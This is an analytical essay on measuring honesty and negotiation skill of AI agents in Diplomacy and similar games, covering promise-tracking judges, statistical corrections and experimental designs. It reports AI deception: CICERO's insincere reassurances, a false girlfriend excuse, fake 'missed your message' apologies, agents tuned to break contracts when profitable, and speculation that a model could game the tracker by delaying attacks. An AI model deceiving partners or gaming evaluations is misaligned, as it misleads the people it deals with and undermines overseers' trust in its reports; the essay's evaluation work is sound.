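The combined columns are more informative. Kimi-K2 and Gemini broke almost the same share of their promises to help or join an attack, but Kimi-K2 broke nearly three times as many of its defence and neutrality promises, most of which a player can keep by leaving someone alone. Mistyped orders seldom cause an attack on a neighbour, so this gap is better evidence of a real difference in reliability, although its size is uncertain with only eight games per model. Mistral-Small's overall rate of broken promises works out at about 46%, not far below Kimi-K2's, largely because a third of its promises were offers of support.

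The tracker's definition of a promise is also broad. The first judge's instructions count "Let's..." and "If you..., then I..." as promises. Suppose France offers to help Germany into Holland in return for support into Belgium, and Germany declines. France owes Germany nothing, but the second judge may still record a betrayal, because its instructions tell it to look at the sender's actions and don't mention the other player's reply. This problem probably affects offence promises most, because players often propose joint attacks that never happen. Offence promises made up 47.9% of Kimi-K2's promises.

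In other cases the tracker would miss a betrayal, because it compares a promise only with the next set of orders. In Fall 1906 of one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, told Italy to pull back two armies and offered talks on a demilitarised zone in return. Italy complied, and France invaded in Spring 1908. The tracker could count the 1906 offer as kept.

To check the judging, Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o label 50 messages at three temperature settings. The labels agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa has the same formula as AC1 but estimates chance agreement differently. Here it puts chance agreement at 68%, so the 84% is less impressive than it sounds. More importantly, the check compared GPT-4o only with itself. If it wrongly labels every unaccepted offer as a promise, it will repeat the error at all three temperatures, which will raise the agreement score.

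### A judge that suspects everyone

Wongkamjan and colleagues compared a model judge's verdicts with people's own labels, using Llama 3.1 8B and 1,000 messages, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. The judge was also given the board and the orders that CICERO's planning engine predicted for the sender. It labeled 45.5% of the messages deceptive, catching 55% of the real lies but also flagging 412 truthful messages, often because the sender had proposed something other than CICERO's preferred move.

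A judge like this can hardly distinguish an honest player from a liar. If its error rates stayed the same and real lies rose from 8% of messages to 30%, the share of messages it flagged would rise only from 45.5% to about 48%. Llama 3.1 8B is a small, old model and newer judges should do better, but an evaluator would need to measure how much better before trusting the betrayal rates they produce.

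The researchers' own detector looks for offers that are too good to be true. It uses CICERO's estimate of how well each player is likely to do, and calculates three quantities for each proposal. If Germany proposes the attack on Belgium, they are:

- **Bait:** how much France would gain by accepting, if Germany kept its word.
- **Switch:** how much France would lose if it accepted and Germany then did something else.
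- **Edge:** how much Germany would gain from France's acceptance if Germany had been planning something else.

Germany could gain a large advantage by persuading France to move its army from Burgundy to Belgium. If that army holds with support from Paris, a German attack from Ruhr with support from Munich fails, 2 against 2. An army that tries to move can't receive support to hold, so the same attack succeeds if France orders the move.

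A classifier combines these values with the wording of the message. On the same 1,000 messages, it flagged 20, of which 19 were real lies (95% precision), but it missed 61 of the 80 lies. In 41 of the missed lies, the software found no specific proposal to evaluate. On a larger collection of games, human reviewers agreed with 73% of its flags.

The one truthful message it flagged came from Germany, which could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its word. The three values measure how tempting a betrayal is, not whether a player intends one. An evaluator can still use them to find promises that a player would have gained by breaking, since keeping any other promise is weak evidence of honesty.

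### Was CICERO honest?

How dishonest a player appears depends partly on whether a sincere promise that the player later abandons counts as dishonest. Bakhtin and colleagues tried to make CICERO largely honest by tying its messages to the orders it was planning when it wrote them. Mike Lewis, one of its designers, went further, saying that CICERO would never intentionally backstab.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* (2023), using transcripts of CICERO's games. In one, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany that Germany would invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone moved there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another exchange, it agreed on a demilitarised zone with England and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression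 agreement with Russia. When the Russian player asked why, CICERO said it had expected Russia to attack first.

CICERO's design could explain the last two cases without a planned lie. The engine recomputed its plan after every message, so CICERO could make a promise that matched its current plan and break it minutes later when the plan changed. Park and colleagues argue that this can't explain the North Sea case, because CICERO had already made its plan with Germany when it reassured England. The order of the messages supports this argument. The engine's saved plan from the moment CICERO wrote to England would be stronger evidence, because CICERO could have changed its plan more than once between the two conversations.

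The two sides also use different standards. Bakhtin and colleagues' method aimed for messages that matched CICERO's current plan. Park and colleagues require that a promise be honest when made and later kept. They define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, so they don't have to show that CICERO had intentions in the human sense.

Their examples refute the claim that CICERO would never backstab, but a few selected cases can't show how often it did. CICERO could still have been "largely honest", and testing that would require counting the promises it kept and broke across all 40 games.

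When a player asked CICERO where it had been during a ten-minute outage, it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. CICERO's honesty training linked messages to planned orders, so the training offered little protection against false statements about anything else.

### Agreements that a program can check

Park and colleagues had to interpret free-form conversation. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) avoided that problem in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* by having agents negotiate formal contracts for the next turn, without using language.

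Under a peace contract, neither player may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else do so. If France and Germany have such a contract, a German move from Ruhr to French-occupied Burgundy breaks it, but failing to support France doesn't. A second type of contract lists the exact orders both players will give, so Germany would have to support France if the contract listed that order. Software can check either type without a judge.

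When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as those that couldn't. When some agents could break their contracts, the most effective of them assumed that its partner would keep the agreement and looked for the best orders in response. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. One type of agent refused to negotiate again with anyone who had broken a contract with it. The other, a sanctioning agent, spent the rest of the game trying to hurt the offender as well as help itself. It chose orders to maximise:

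V_i − α × V_j

V_i is the agent's own estimated chance of winning, V_j is the offender's, and α is the weight the agent gives to punishment, which the researchers set to 1. Sanctioning worked better, and when most players did it, habitual contract-breakers won less often than the players punishing them.

The researchers then tuned a contract-breaker to play against six sanctioning agents. It kept every agreement until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. The best version kept at least 99.7% of its contracts. It broke the others late, on average at turn 82, while games with peace contracts lasted 101 turns. It won about 53% of the games in which it broke a contract, but these were rare, so overall it won only 1% to 2% more often than the sanctioning agents.

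This agent would look almost perfectly honest by the tracker's measure, although its rule was to betray a partner whenever the gain was large enough. A low betrayal rate may therefore mean only that good opportunities were rare or that the other players punished cheating. The evaluator needs to look separately at promises the player could have broken profitably and safely.

Punishment also harms the punisher, and Kramár and colleagues found that sanctioning was not a fully stable strategy. Their agents always gave legal orders, so they never punished an honest mistake. Language models make such mistakes often, so sanctioning players could easily start a feud over a mistyped support order.

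### Promises a model never made

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) considered whether a model had an opportunity to gain from breaking its word. They tested nine models in six simple games with three to five players. In the prompt, they told the model what it had publicly announced, such as a plan to catch two fish, and what the others had announced. They then instructed it to choose its real action to maximise its payout. Across the games, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases.

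The researchers sorted these departures by who would benefit if everyone else did as they had announced:

| Type | Effect on the model | Effect on the group | Rate when possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse off | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse off | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Doesn't gain | Better off | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Doesn't gain | No better off | 19.3% |

A model that says it will stay at home and then goes to a half-empty bar has made a win-win departure from its stated plan. This hardly counts as a broken promise, since it harms nobody.

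A bigger problem with the 56.6% is that a model could exceed it just by ignoring its own announcement. The researchers assigned the announcements, covering every option equally, so that all models would face the same choices. If a model ignores its own announcement and picks the best reply to what the others announced, its choice will differ from the assigned announcement half the time in a game with two options and five times out of six (83.3%) in a game with six. Three of the games have two options and three have six, so this model would average 66.7%.

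GPT-5-mini departed from the announcement 66.7% of the time on average, with a rate of 50% in every two-option game and 83% in every six-option game. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash came close, at 63.9% and 68.2%, while Qwen3-30B's rate was only 29.4%. The high rates therefore seem to come from treating the announcement as irrelevant, which fits the researchers' conclusion that most of this behaviour is unreflective pursuit of payoff. GPT-5.1 rated the models' reasoning in 20,428 of these cases, and most showed little awareness of breaking a promise. The prompt asked for only brief reasoning, which may also have lowered the awareness scores.

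Shi and colleagues argue that a model that departs from an assigned announcement would probably depart from its own too. That may be true, but the experiment doesn't test it. In *When Agents Lie*, the same team let models write their own announcements, and how often they broke them varied widely with the model and the game.

### When the safest lie is silence

Those announcement games require every player to speak, so a model that plans to act against the group has to make a false announcement. Shi and colleagues tested whether this requirement explained the high rates of planned lying. They used the resource-gathering simulation in which 28.65% of messages between agents with fully aligned goals were deceptive. The agents all ran GPT-5.4 and could talk freely or stay silent.

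About four in five deceptive rounds were premeditated when the agents' goals competed, compared with only about one in five when their goals aligned. But 61% to 93% of the premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message, because the agents had planned to withhold something. A judge that labels messages would have missed the deception in those rounds.

The silence also affects the comparison between aligned and competing agents. Competing agents hoarded resources and largely stopped talking, so they had fewer chances to send a deceptive message. The gap between the two groups was much wider when the researchers counted deception per opportunity than when they counted it per message.

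So the test procedure influences what kind of lying an evaluator finds, although this evidence comes from one model in one simulation. Diplomacy also lets players stay silent. Germany could attack Burgundy without having promised France anything, and its betrayal rate would stay at zero. An evaluator should record attacks on partners who received no warning, but count them separately from broken promises, because players have no general duty to reveal their plans.

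### Does a lie in Diplomacy count?

There is a good case that betrayal in Diplomacy doesn't show a model is dishonest in general, since the rules allow betrayal and the prompt may tell the model that only reaching 18 centres counts as success. Honest people also betray one another in this game and remain friends.

But models also deceive in settings that don't invite it. *Four Bridges* (2026), which presents a new game for measuring deception, lists several recent studies in which agents deceived one another without being told to. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents lied about whether they would cooperate even though the setting was cooperative. People also give AI agents goals to pursue in business negotiations, where some bluffing is customary and the limits are unclear. A model that readily takes a competitive goal as permission to lie could do the same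 there.

The disagreement is about whether the model treats the game as a special case. An evaluator can test this by changing the instructions, since the betrayal rate in ordinary games can't settle it. One version could tell the model to make no promise that it doesn't intend to keep. If it still makes insincere promises, the game's conventions don't excuse them. Another version could present the same position as a negotiation between seven companies, without naming Diplomacy.

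The evaluator can also ask the model, outside the game, whether it intended to keep a particular promise, then compare its answer with its saved plan. Diplomacy's rules allow players to lie to their rivals but don't cover lies to the evaluator, so a model can still be expected to answer the evaluator truthfully.

### A measurement recipe

A better promise tracker would save more information during the game and leave less to the judge:

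1. **Save the plan before the promise.** Before each negotiation round, the model writes down the orders it currently expects to give. Duffy and colleagues' harness asks for a private summary after each round, which is too late to show what the model intended when it wrote that round's messages. Their prompt also asks whether the model intends to fulfil its agreements, which may put the idea of breaking them into play. The evaluator should run some games without the extra question, to see whether writing a plan changes behaviour.
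2. **Turn each promise into a checkable order.** The record should name the unit, the promised action, the turn and any condition, and show whether the other player accepted. A promise that lasts several turns stays open until it expires.
3. **Read the raw order.** The model's original reply shows whether it wrote a wrong province name or decided not to help.
4. **Have people label a sample.** Two people should independently label a few hundred messages, including some in which the judge found no promise, and label enough from each model to show whether the judge misreads one model's style more than another's. They should also check a sample of the judge's decisions about which promises the players broke.
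5. **Identify the real tests.** For each promise, the evaluator estimates whether breaking it would have paid, by replaying the turn with different orders or using a program that evaluates positions. The betrayal rate for those promises belongs beside the overall rate.

The human labels also allow a correction for the judge's mistakes:

Corrected rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

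The detection rate is the share of broken promises that the judge labels as broken, and the false-alarm rate is the share of kept promises that it labels as broken. If these are 90% and 20%, a measured betrayal rate of 45% corresponds to a real one of about 36%. The correction divides by the difference between the two rates. With Llama 3.1 8B's rates for lies, 55% and 45%, that difference is only 10 percentage points, so small that the correction would be useless.

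As an invented example, suppose the original tracker finds 50 German promises of support and counts 35 as broken, a betrayal rate of 70%. The fuller record shows that France never accepted 10 of the 35, which leaves 40 real agreements:

| Outcome | Promises | Share of the 40 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 15 | 37.5% |
| Attempted, but with a mistaken order | 9 | 22.5% |
| Sincere when made, later abandoned | 10 | 25% |
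| Insincere from the start | 6 | 15% |

Germany is still an unreliable ally, since it delivered the promised support less than half the time. But it broke 40% of its agreements on purpose, not 70%, and its saved plans show that it intended to deceive in only 15%.

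## Separating good orders from good negotiation

Suppose France takes Belgium from England. It may have persuaded Germany to support the attack, or it may have guessed that the English army was about to leave and moved in alone. The score is the same either way. A player that chooses its orders well enough can win a game even if its messages achieve nothing, and an evaluator who looks only at results could mistake it for a good negotiator.

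Diplodocus, Meta's no-press program, played at expert level without sending any messages. Two versions of it played 50 games each in a tournament with people, and *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* ranks them first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. Their average scores were 27% and 26%. The person ranked between them averaged 25%, but over only 13 games. The researchers caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. If a program that strong also sent messages, its wins would be poor evidence that the messages were good.

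### Did CICERO's messages help it win?

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues studied this problem in CICERO, whose planning engine chose its orders and steered its messages. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of CICERO in the other seats. The people came from Diplomacy forums and knew that some of their opponents were programs, but not which ones. Games typically ended after 14 movement turns of ten minutes each.

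A copy of CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. This is less lopsided than it sounds, because CICERO filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally good. Still, luck alone would produce 20 or more wins only about 1% of the time. CICERO also finished with more centres than people did, on average, with every power:

| Power | People's average | CICERO's average | CICERO's lead |
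|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

People played England only five times and France 14 times, so the comparisons for single powers are rough.

To find out what the messages contributed, the researchers compared three records of each turn. Before negotiating, people entered the orders they were planning to give, and the software logged CICERO's own plans. A language program then converted the messages into specific actions, such as a German fleet moving to Sweden. Finally, the researchers checked both against the orders that the players gave. They defined two events:

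- **Persuasion:** the listener gives an order that the sender suggested and that was not in the listener's original plan.
- **Broken commitment:** a player says it will give an order, or agrees to give it, and then doesn't.

France would get credit for persuasion if Germany had planned to hold in Ruhr but ordered support for France's move into Belgium after France asked for it.

| Sender and listener | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
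|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to CICERO | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| CICERO to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People and CICERO both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but people succeeded with other people about twice as often as CICERO did. The persuasion detector was fairly reliable, with 72% recall and 81% precision against expert labels. However, the definition doesn't separate persuasion from coincidence. Germany might have noticed the attack on Belgium on its own, or heard about it from Russia.

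CICERO was also at a disadvantage because people became good at working out which players were programs, and distrusted them. They marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. In a survey, 52% disagreed that they could make plans with the AI players, while 31% disagreed that they could do so with the human players. Some people may have turned down sensible proposals because a machine had made them.

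The figures on broken commitments need more care, since only 51% of the cases the detector reported were real. It raised a false alarm on about 0.4% of messages, which is not far below CICERO's entire uncorrected rate. Applying the correction for a judge's mistakes gives about 0.5% for CICERO's messages to people and 1.6% for people's messages to each other. This widens the gap from twofold to threefold, if the detector makes the same mistakes with both kinds of sender.

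People also labelled 318 of their own messages as lies. They sent 273 of these to CICERO, about 5.3% of the messages it received, and 45 to other people, about 2.0% of the messages those people received. The human recipients spotted five of the 45.

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that CICERO is less deceptive and less persuasive than people, and they treat both as gaps in its mastery of the game. CICERO deceives less partly by design, because Meta tied CICERO's messages to its plans. Its weaker persuasion is stronger evidence against the idea that it won by diplomacy.

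The researchers also tested the value of talk directly, in 180 games among seven copies of CICERO. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four could not. The three talkers used CICERO's normal messages in 60 games and only messages about game actions in another 60. In the last 60, they sent messages picked at random from old human games, matched to the right powers and year but unrelated to the position on the board.

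The messages about game actions did best, but they gained only 0.2 centres more than the random ones (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres. The researchers take the contrast as support for their view that tactics drive CICERO's results, but the 2.8-centre difference shows only that France is a better seat. The relevant figure is the 0.2, and its interval includes a gain of nearly one centre, which is substantial when the average power holds fewer than five. The copies also shared a planning engine, so each could predict the others fairly well without messages. Messages may matter more among people, who are harder to predict.

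Jonathan May, one of the researchers, is blunter in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*: "If you pay attention to what it's saying over the game, it's garbage." May adds that the messages don't reflect what CICERO is doing. That seems too strong, because CICERO broke fewer of its specific commitments than people did. A series of games between people and a CICERO that can't negotiate normally would settle the matter. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed five to ten such games as future work, with CICERO limited to messages about moves. If CICERO still wins under that limit, its conversation is unlikely to be the reason for its success.

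### Persuasion outside the messages

The expert player Markus Zijlstra, who worked with Meta on CICERO, describes both programs in *AI Finds A Way*, and his account makes the division between orders and talk less clear. In one no-press game, he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Italy moved into an Austrian home centre, which players usually treat as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported Austrian units when this served no tactical purpose. Zijlstra took these orders as an offer of friendship, began to cooperate, and left Austria a little exposed. Italy immediately launched a crippling attack.

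Diplodocus had won an ally and stabbed it without sending a message. Its fleet-heavy play as Germany also depended on what the neighbours believed. France could have attacked Germany's weak western border, but most French players left it alone because a German navy didn't look like a threat. Other choices were closer to pure calculation. Playing England, Diplodocus once abandoned its entire homeland, which left it unable to build new units, then fought its way back in and finished in a very strong position. Zijlstra now fights harder for safe areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia when under attack, but still considers the full German opening too risky.

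When CICERO planned something that a neighbour would dislike, it often stopped writing to that neighbour. Its filter rejected every honest message it drafted about the plan, because sending them would have hurt its position. On the next turn, CICERO would often apologise and say it hadn't seen the neighbour's message in time. Players frequently accepted this as an honest mistake and kept working with it, as long as it didn't repeat the excuse too often.

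If Zijlstra is right, CICERO's talk did help it, but comparing its promises with its orders would miss this, because neither silence nor a false excuse names an order that anyone can check. These are one expert's recollections, though, and they can't show how many centres the excuses gained. The lesson from Diplodocus is more important for evaluators. Players can still persuade each other with their units when messages are switched off, so comparing full press with no press measures only what words add to those signals.

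### General models with talk on and off

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with general language models. In its main setting, four models shared the seven powers, and the model under test played Russia. OpenAI's o1 finished with 17 centres without negotiation and 10 with it, while DeepSeek-R1 finished with 16 both times. Newer models have since superseded both. *SPIN-Bench* ran only one game with negotiation and one without in each setting, so DeepSeek-R1's identical scores can't show that negotiation made no difference to it.

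The evidence about o1 is slightly better, because its total fell in all four settings:

| Models in the game | Powers o1 played | Centres, silent | Centres, talking | Attacks ordered, silent | Attacks ordered, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Italy, Russia, Turkey | 27 | 15 | 20 | 16 |
| 3 | Russia, Turkey | 20 | 10 | 23 | 5 |
| 4 | Russia | 17 | 10 | 64 | 12 |
| 5 | Germany | 15 | 4 | 34 | 12 |

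Even if talk made no difference, all four results would fall by chance one time in sixteen. Yao and colleagues suggest that intense social interaction disrupted o1's planning. But the share of its attacks that succeeded rose in every setting, from 44% to 83% in the four-model game, whereas disrupted planning should have lowered it. Perhaps the conversations led o1 to attack less, or its rivals used them to unite against it. The fall in attacks fits both explanations, because a power with fewer centres also has fewer units to attack with.

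The researchers then used a model judge to label 1,864 messages from games in which six models played all seven powers. The judge noted whether each message matched the sender's declared strategy, whether the other player accepted its proposals, and who would benefit from them. It also recorded whether each message promoted peace or conflict, acknowledged the other player's point of view, or set conditions.

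On these measures, o1 looked like the best diplomat. Other players accepted 67% of its proposals, compared with 37% for GPT-4o, and it sent about nine peaceful messages for every hostile one. DeepSeek-R1 sent slightly more hostile messages than peaceful ones. Yet in the four-model games, o1 lost seven centres when negotiation was on, more than any other model. o1-preview lost four, and the other four models held steady or gained. A proposal counts as accepted if the reply signals agreement or doesn't contest it, so o1's high acceptance rate may only mean that it proposed things its neighbours would readily agree to. The first measure didn't distinguish the models, since all six scored above 98%.

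Yao and colleagues checked the judge by labelling 5% of the messages themselves, and their labels matched the judge's in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the measure. The main text names Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, but an appendix describes giving the negotiations to o1, which was also one of the players and so may have labelled its own messages.

More recent models seem able to benefit from talking, at least in a game that makes it easier. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a four-player game based on *Risk*. The board has only 12 territories, and each player has a secret goal of conquering two regions. Players can see only the areas they hold or border, so they have information to trade. They can also send troops to help one another, but agreements are not binding.

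Over 162 starting positions, ordinary agents won 22.2% of games. When the researchers stopped the tested agent from negotiating, it won 12.3%. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. Agents that could negotiate with just one partner won 16.7%, which is too close to 22.2% to rule out luck. O'Neill and colleagues deliberately reduced the amount of planning required because they believe planning ability matters more than coordination in Diplomacy. Their result therefore shows that these models can use talk to win, but not that they would gain as much from it in Diplomacy.

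The games with people also cast doubt on acceptance rates as a measure of negotiating skill. People reached a deal in 83.5% of their negotiations and the ordinary agents in 94.0%, but people won almost twice as often from the same starting positions. People promised to send troops in about 6% of deals and the agents in about 38%, so an agent with a high acceptance rate may be giving away too much.

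### The o3 and Kimi-K2 comparison

The most suggestive result in Diplomacy comes from the France benchmark, where Duffy and colleagues found that o3's lead over Kimi-K2 shrank from 3.1 points in silent games to 0.65 in games with negotiation. This reduction of 2.45 points may be chance, because it is smaller than its standard error of about 2.8. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from −3.0 to 7.9, so negotiation could have reduced o3's lead by almost eight points or increased it by three. An evaluator would need about 205 games in each of the four conditions, instead of 20, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size.

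Even a real change could have several causes. Kimi-K2 might have gained from talking, or o3 might have lost from it, and the gap between them could look the same either way. Negotiation also makes the prompt longer, and Duffy and colleagues found that models' orders succeed less often as the prompt grows. Anyone repeating the comparison should publish all four average scores and include a condition in which players receive irrelevant messages of the usual length.

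### A four-cell experiment

Comparing games with and without negotiation does not control for the quality of the model's orders. A better design varies both who writes the orders and whether the model can negotiate. The model writes its own orders in half of the games, and a fixed engine, such as a strong no-press program, writes them in the other half. Within each half, the model can negotiate in some games and must stay silent in the rest. The same six opponents play in every condition, and the tested seat rotates through all seven powers.

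Here are invented results for two models, as average sum-of-squares shares:

| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Own orders, silent | 10% | 17% |
| Own orders, talking | 16% | 16% |
| Engine's orders, silent | 22% | 22% |
| Engine's orders, talking | 24% | 19% |

An ordinary full-press test would produce only the second row, where the models appear equally good. The other rows show that A chooses poor orders but gains six points from its messages, while B chooses better orders but gains nothing from its messages. Both models score 22% in the third row because neither contributes anything in that condition, so the evaluator needs to run it only once.

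A's talk is worth six points with its own orders and only two with the engine's. The difference between these effects is the interaction:

Interaction = (24 − 22) − (16 − 10) = −4 points

With no interaction, negotiation would change the score by the same amount whoever wrote the orders, and the evaluator could give each model one score for orders and another for negotiation. With an interaction of −4, the effect of A's negotiation depends on who writes the orders, so A's negotiating skill has no single value. The engine's orders may already capture most of the gains that allies would have brought A, or they may break A's promises. The evaluator can't tell which from the scores alone.

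Interactions also take many games to measure, because the estimate combines the uncertainty of all four averages. If single-game scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an evaluator needs about 175 games per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting A's six-point gain from talking. Detecting the four-point interaction takes about 780 games per condition, or more than 3,000 in total.

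The evaluator must also decide whether to silence all seven players or only the one being tested. If all seven are silent, the other players lose their alliances too, and the comparison measures how the whole game changes. Silencing only the tested player, as O'Neill and colleagues did, measures what that player gains from talking, but the others may attack it just because it never answers. Sending stock replies on its behalf would help to separate the benefit of useful messages from the benefit of replying at all.

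In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) came close to this design with human players. They adapted CICERO to recommend both moves and messages, and varied the advice that players received over a dozen games. The advice helped novices compete with experienced players and sometimes beat them. Reading the advice could help even when players didn't follow it. This makes it harder to separate the effect of better orders from that of better negotiation, since someone who reads a recommended move may also negotiate differently.

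### Where the design breaks down

Swapping orders and messages separately, as the four cells require, can break promises, because a promise is a statement about future orders. Suppose the model playing Germany promises to support France from Ruhr, but the engine, which has no access to the messages, orders an attack on Burgundy. France will see a betrayal that the model never chose. After a few turns nobody will believe Germany, and the model's negotiation will look worthless even if its messages were persuasive at first.

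The evaluator could show the model the engine's orders before it negotiates. Its promises would then be accurate, but it couldn't change the orders, so a model playing Germany couldn't accept a better offer from France. Letting the engine revise its orders after reading the messages, as CICERO's did, would make bargaining possible again. But the engine's orders would then depend on the messages, and part of the apparent benefit of negotiation would come from how well the engine interprets them.

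A workable compromise is to let the model make a list of commitments and have the engine choose the best orders that honour them. The engine can then also estimate how much each promise lowers a player's expected share. Suppose Germany's expected share is 24% if it can move freely and 21% if it must support France, a loss of three points. If France offers help in return that would raise Germany's share from 21% to 26%, the deal leaves Germany two points better off than moving freely, and a good negotiator should take it. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how well the engine predicts the other players. The method also rules out betrayal, so it measures whether a model can find good bargains but not whether it would keep them.

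An evaluator can also run a narrower test of persuasion without replacing the orders. Critical State Analysis lets the evaluator replay one turn many times and count how often Germany supports the French attack on Belgium when France asks for help, when France sends an irrelevant message of similar length, and when France says nothing. If the rates are 45%, 15% and 10%, asking for help raised the chance of support by about 30 percentage points compared with sending an irrelevant message. Unlike the definition that Wongkamjan and colleagues used, this measure gives France no credit for support that Germany would have offered anyway. The evaluator can then let the engine resolve the orders and see whether the extra support captured Belgium.

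## Checking for memorised openings and game records

A model that asks Germany for support in 1901 may have worked out from the map that it needs help, or it may be repeating a strategy article. People have written about Diplomacy for decades, and much of that writing is online, where AI companies collect training text. A model trained on more of it could score higher without being a better negotiator.

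### What a model may have read

The rules are easy to find. *BANDANA*, the Spanish research institute IIIA-CSIC's site for people who build Diplomacy programs, links to a free copy of the rulebook. NADF's *Diplomacy Explained* lists the Diplomacy Archive's strategy pages and several other guides for beginners. The magazine Diplomacy World is free online and reprints old articles, such as one on two-player alliances that last the whole game. Players also publish accounts of their own games, such as *Manifold plays Diplomacy*, which describes a 2023 game year by year.

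There are many records of orders but far fewer of private conversations. The website webDiplomacy keeps a turn-by-turn history of its games, though only the players can see the private ones. Researchers can request by email the collection of 156,468 games used to train DipNet. Of these, 139,835 are on the standard map, but only 100 include messages. The DipNet team also announced a version with about 13.5 million messages but listed it as not yet available. Meta had conversations from 40,408 games when it built CICERO.

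The freely available conversations come from much smaller collections. *It Takes Two to Lie* introduced the twelve games in which players labelled their own lies. *Diplomacy Betrayal Dataset* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) contains records of dealings between allies, half of which end in betrayal. A model has therefore probably been trained on far more opening moves than real negotiations, although strategy articles also discuss which allies each power should seek. Outsiders can't check this, because most companies don't publish their training data.

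Published games between language models now add to this material. *Age of LLM* (2026), which tests models in a two-player war game with diplomacy, published all 54 of its completed games. Duffy and colleagues published their main prompts, the instructions for their promise judges, and messages from two games.

### What memory can do for a player

Any player needs to know the rules, so memorising them is harmless, but memorised openings are more of a problem. In the Lepanto, a well-known opening, Italy works with Austria and ships an army east to attack Turkey. A model that remembers this starts the game with sensible orders and a good idea of whom to write to first, so its early results overstate how well it would find partners in an unfamiliar situation.

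A model could also recognise the test. Duffy and colleagues have publicly explained that the promise tracker checks only the next set of orders. A model that had learned this could wait a turn before attacking and look more honest than it was. There is no evidence that any model has done so.

Duffy and colleagues list resistance to memorisation among Diplomacy's advantages, writing that its open-endedness makes it "impossible to solve through pattern recognition or training data memorization". Murphy lists the same advantage for Agent Island. But Duffy and colleagues also suggest that their models ordered units to hold so often because their training data contained too little Diplomacy strategy. Both can be true if memorisation can't solve the game but can still improve a player's results. A ranking may then partly reflect how much Diplomacy strategy was in each model's training data, and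 the paper doesn't test for this.

The explanation for the holds is also uncertain. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* attributes holding to an innate bias towards defence. In its variant set in ancient China, Claude Opus 4.6 held with 44.3% of its orders in the control games. That figure covers only Han, the weakest of the seven states, which may have had good reason to hold. The study includes no games on the standard map, so it can't show whether unfamiliarity made Claude more passive.

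The best argument for Duffy and colleagues' claim is that games soon diverge from any record. Suppose each power has five equally popular openings. The chance that all seven powers repeat their openings from a particular earlier game is 1 in 5^7, or 1 in 78,125. Among the 139,835 archived games on the standard map, about two would match a new game's board after the first turn. If the second turn varies as much, the chance of matching a particular game through both turns falls to about one in six billion, so the archive almost certainly contains no match.

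But a model playing France can benefit from memory even without a matching board. If France had five equally popular openings, each would appear in about 28,000 of those games. France also has the same neighbours every time, and the same neutral centres in Spain, Portugal and Belgium within reach. Most of the first two years, when players choose their first allies, is therefore familiar. By 1910 no article describes the exact position, but a lucky start in 1901 may still be helping France.

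Testing a model on new positions also doesn't rule out that it relies on learned patterns. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a tiny model only on chess puzzle positions and their best moves. The model could do nothing except choose chess moves, yet it found a correct one in 81.7% of test positions, none of which were in its training data. A chess-trained language model more than 100 times larger found one in 27.9%. A model playing Diplomacy might likewise do well in new positions because they resemble ones in its training data.

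*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models reason in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Part of its evidence is that they play in different styles despite presumably being trained on the same literature. This is weak evidence, since two models could have memorised different parts of that literature or given them different weight. The paper also argues that play between rival models creates situations nobody has recorded. This argument is better, but it applies less to the first turn of a game that always starts from the same position.

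### Comparing openings

No published study appears to have tested language models for memorised play in Diplomacy. The cheapest test would be to compare a model's first-year orders with those of human players:

1. From the archive, calculate how often people chose each set of Spring 1901 orders for each power.
2. Replay the model's first turn about 100 times for each power, and calculate the same shares.
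3. For each opening, take the smaller of the two shares, and add these up.

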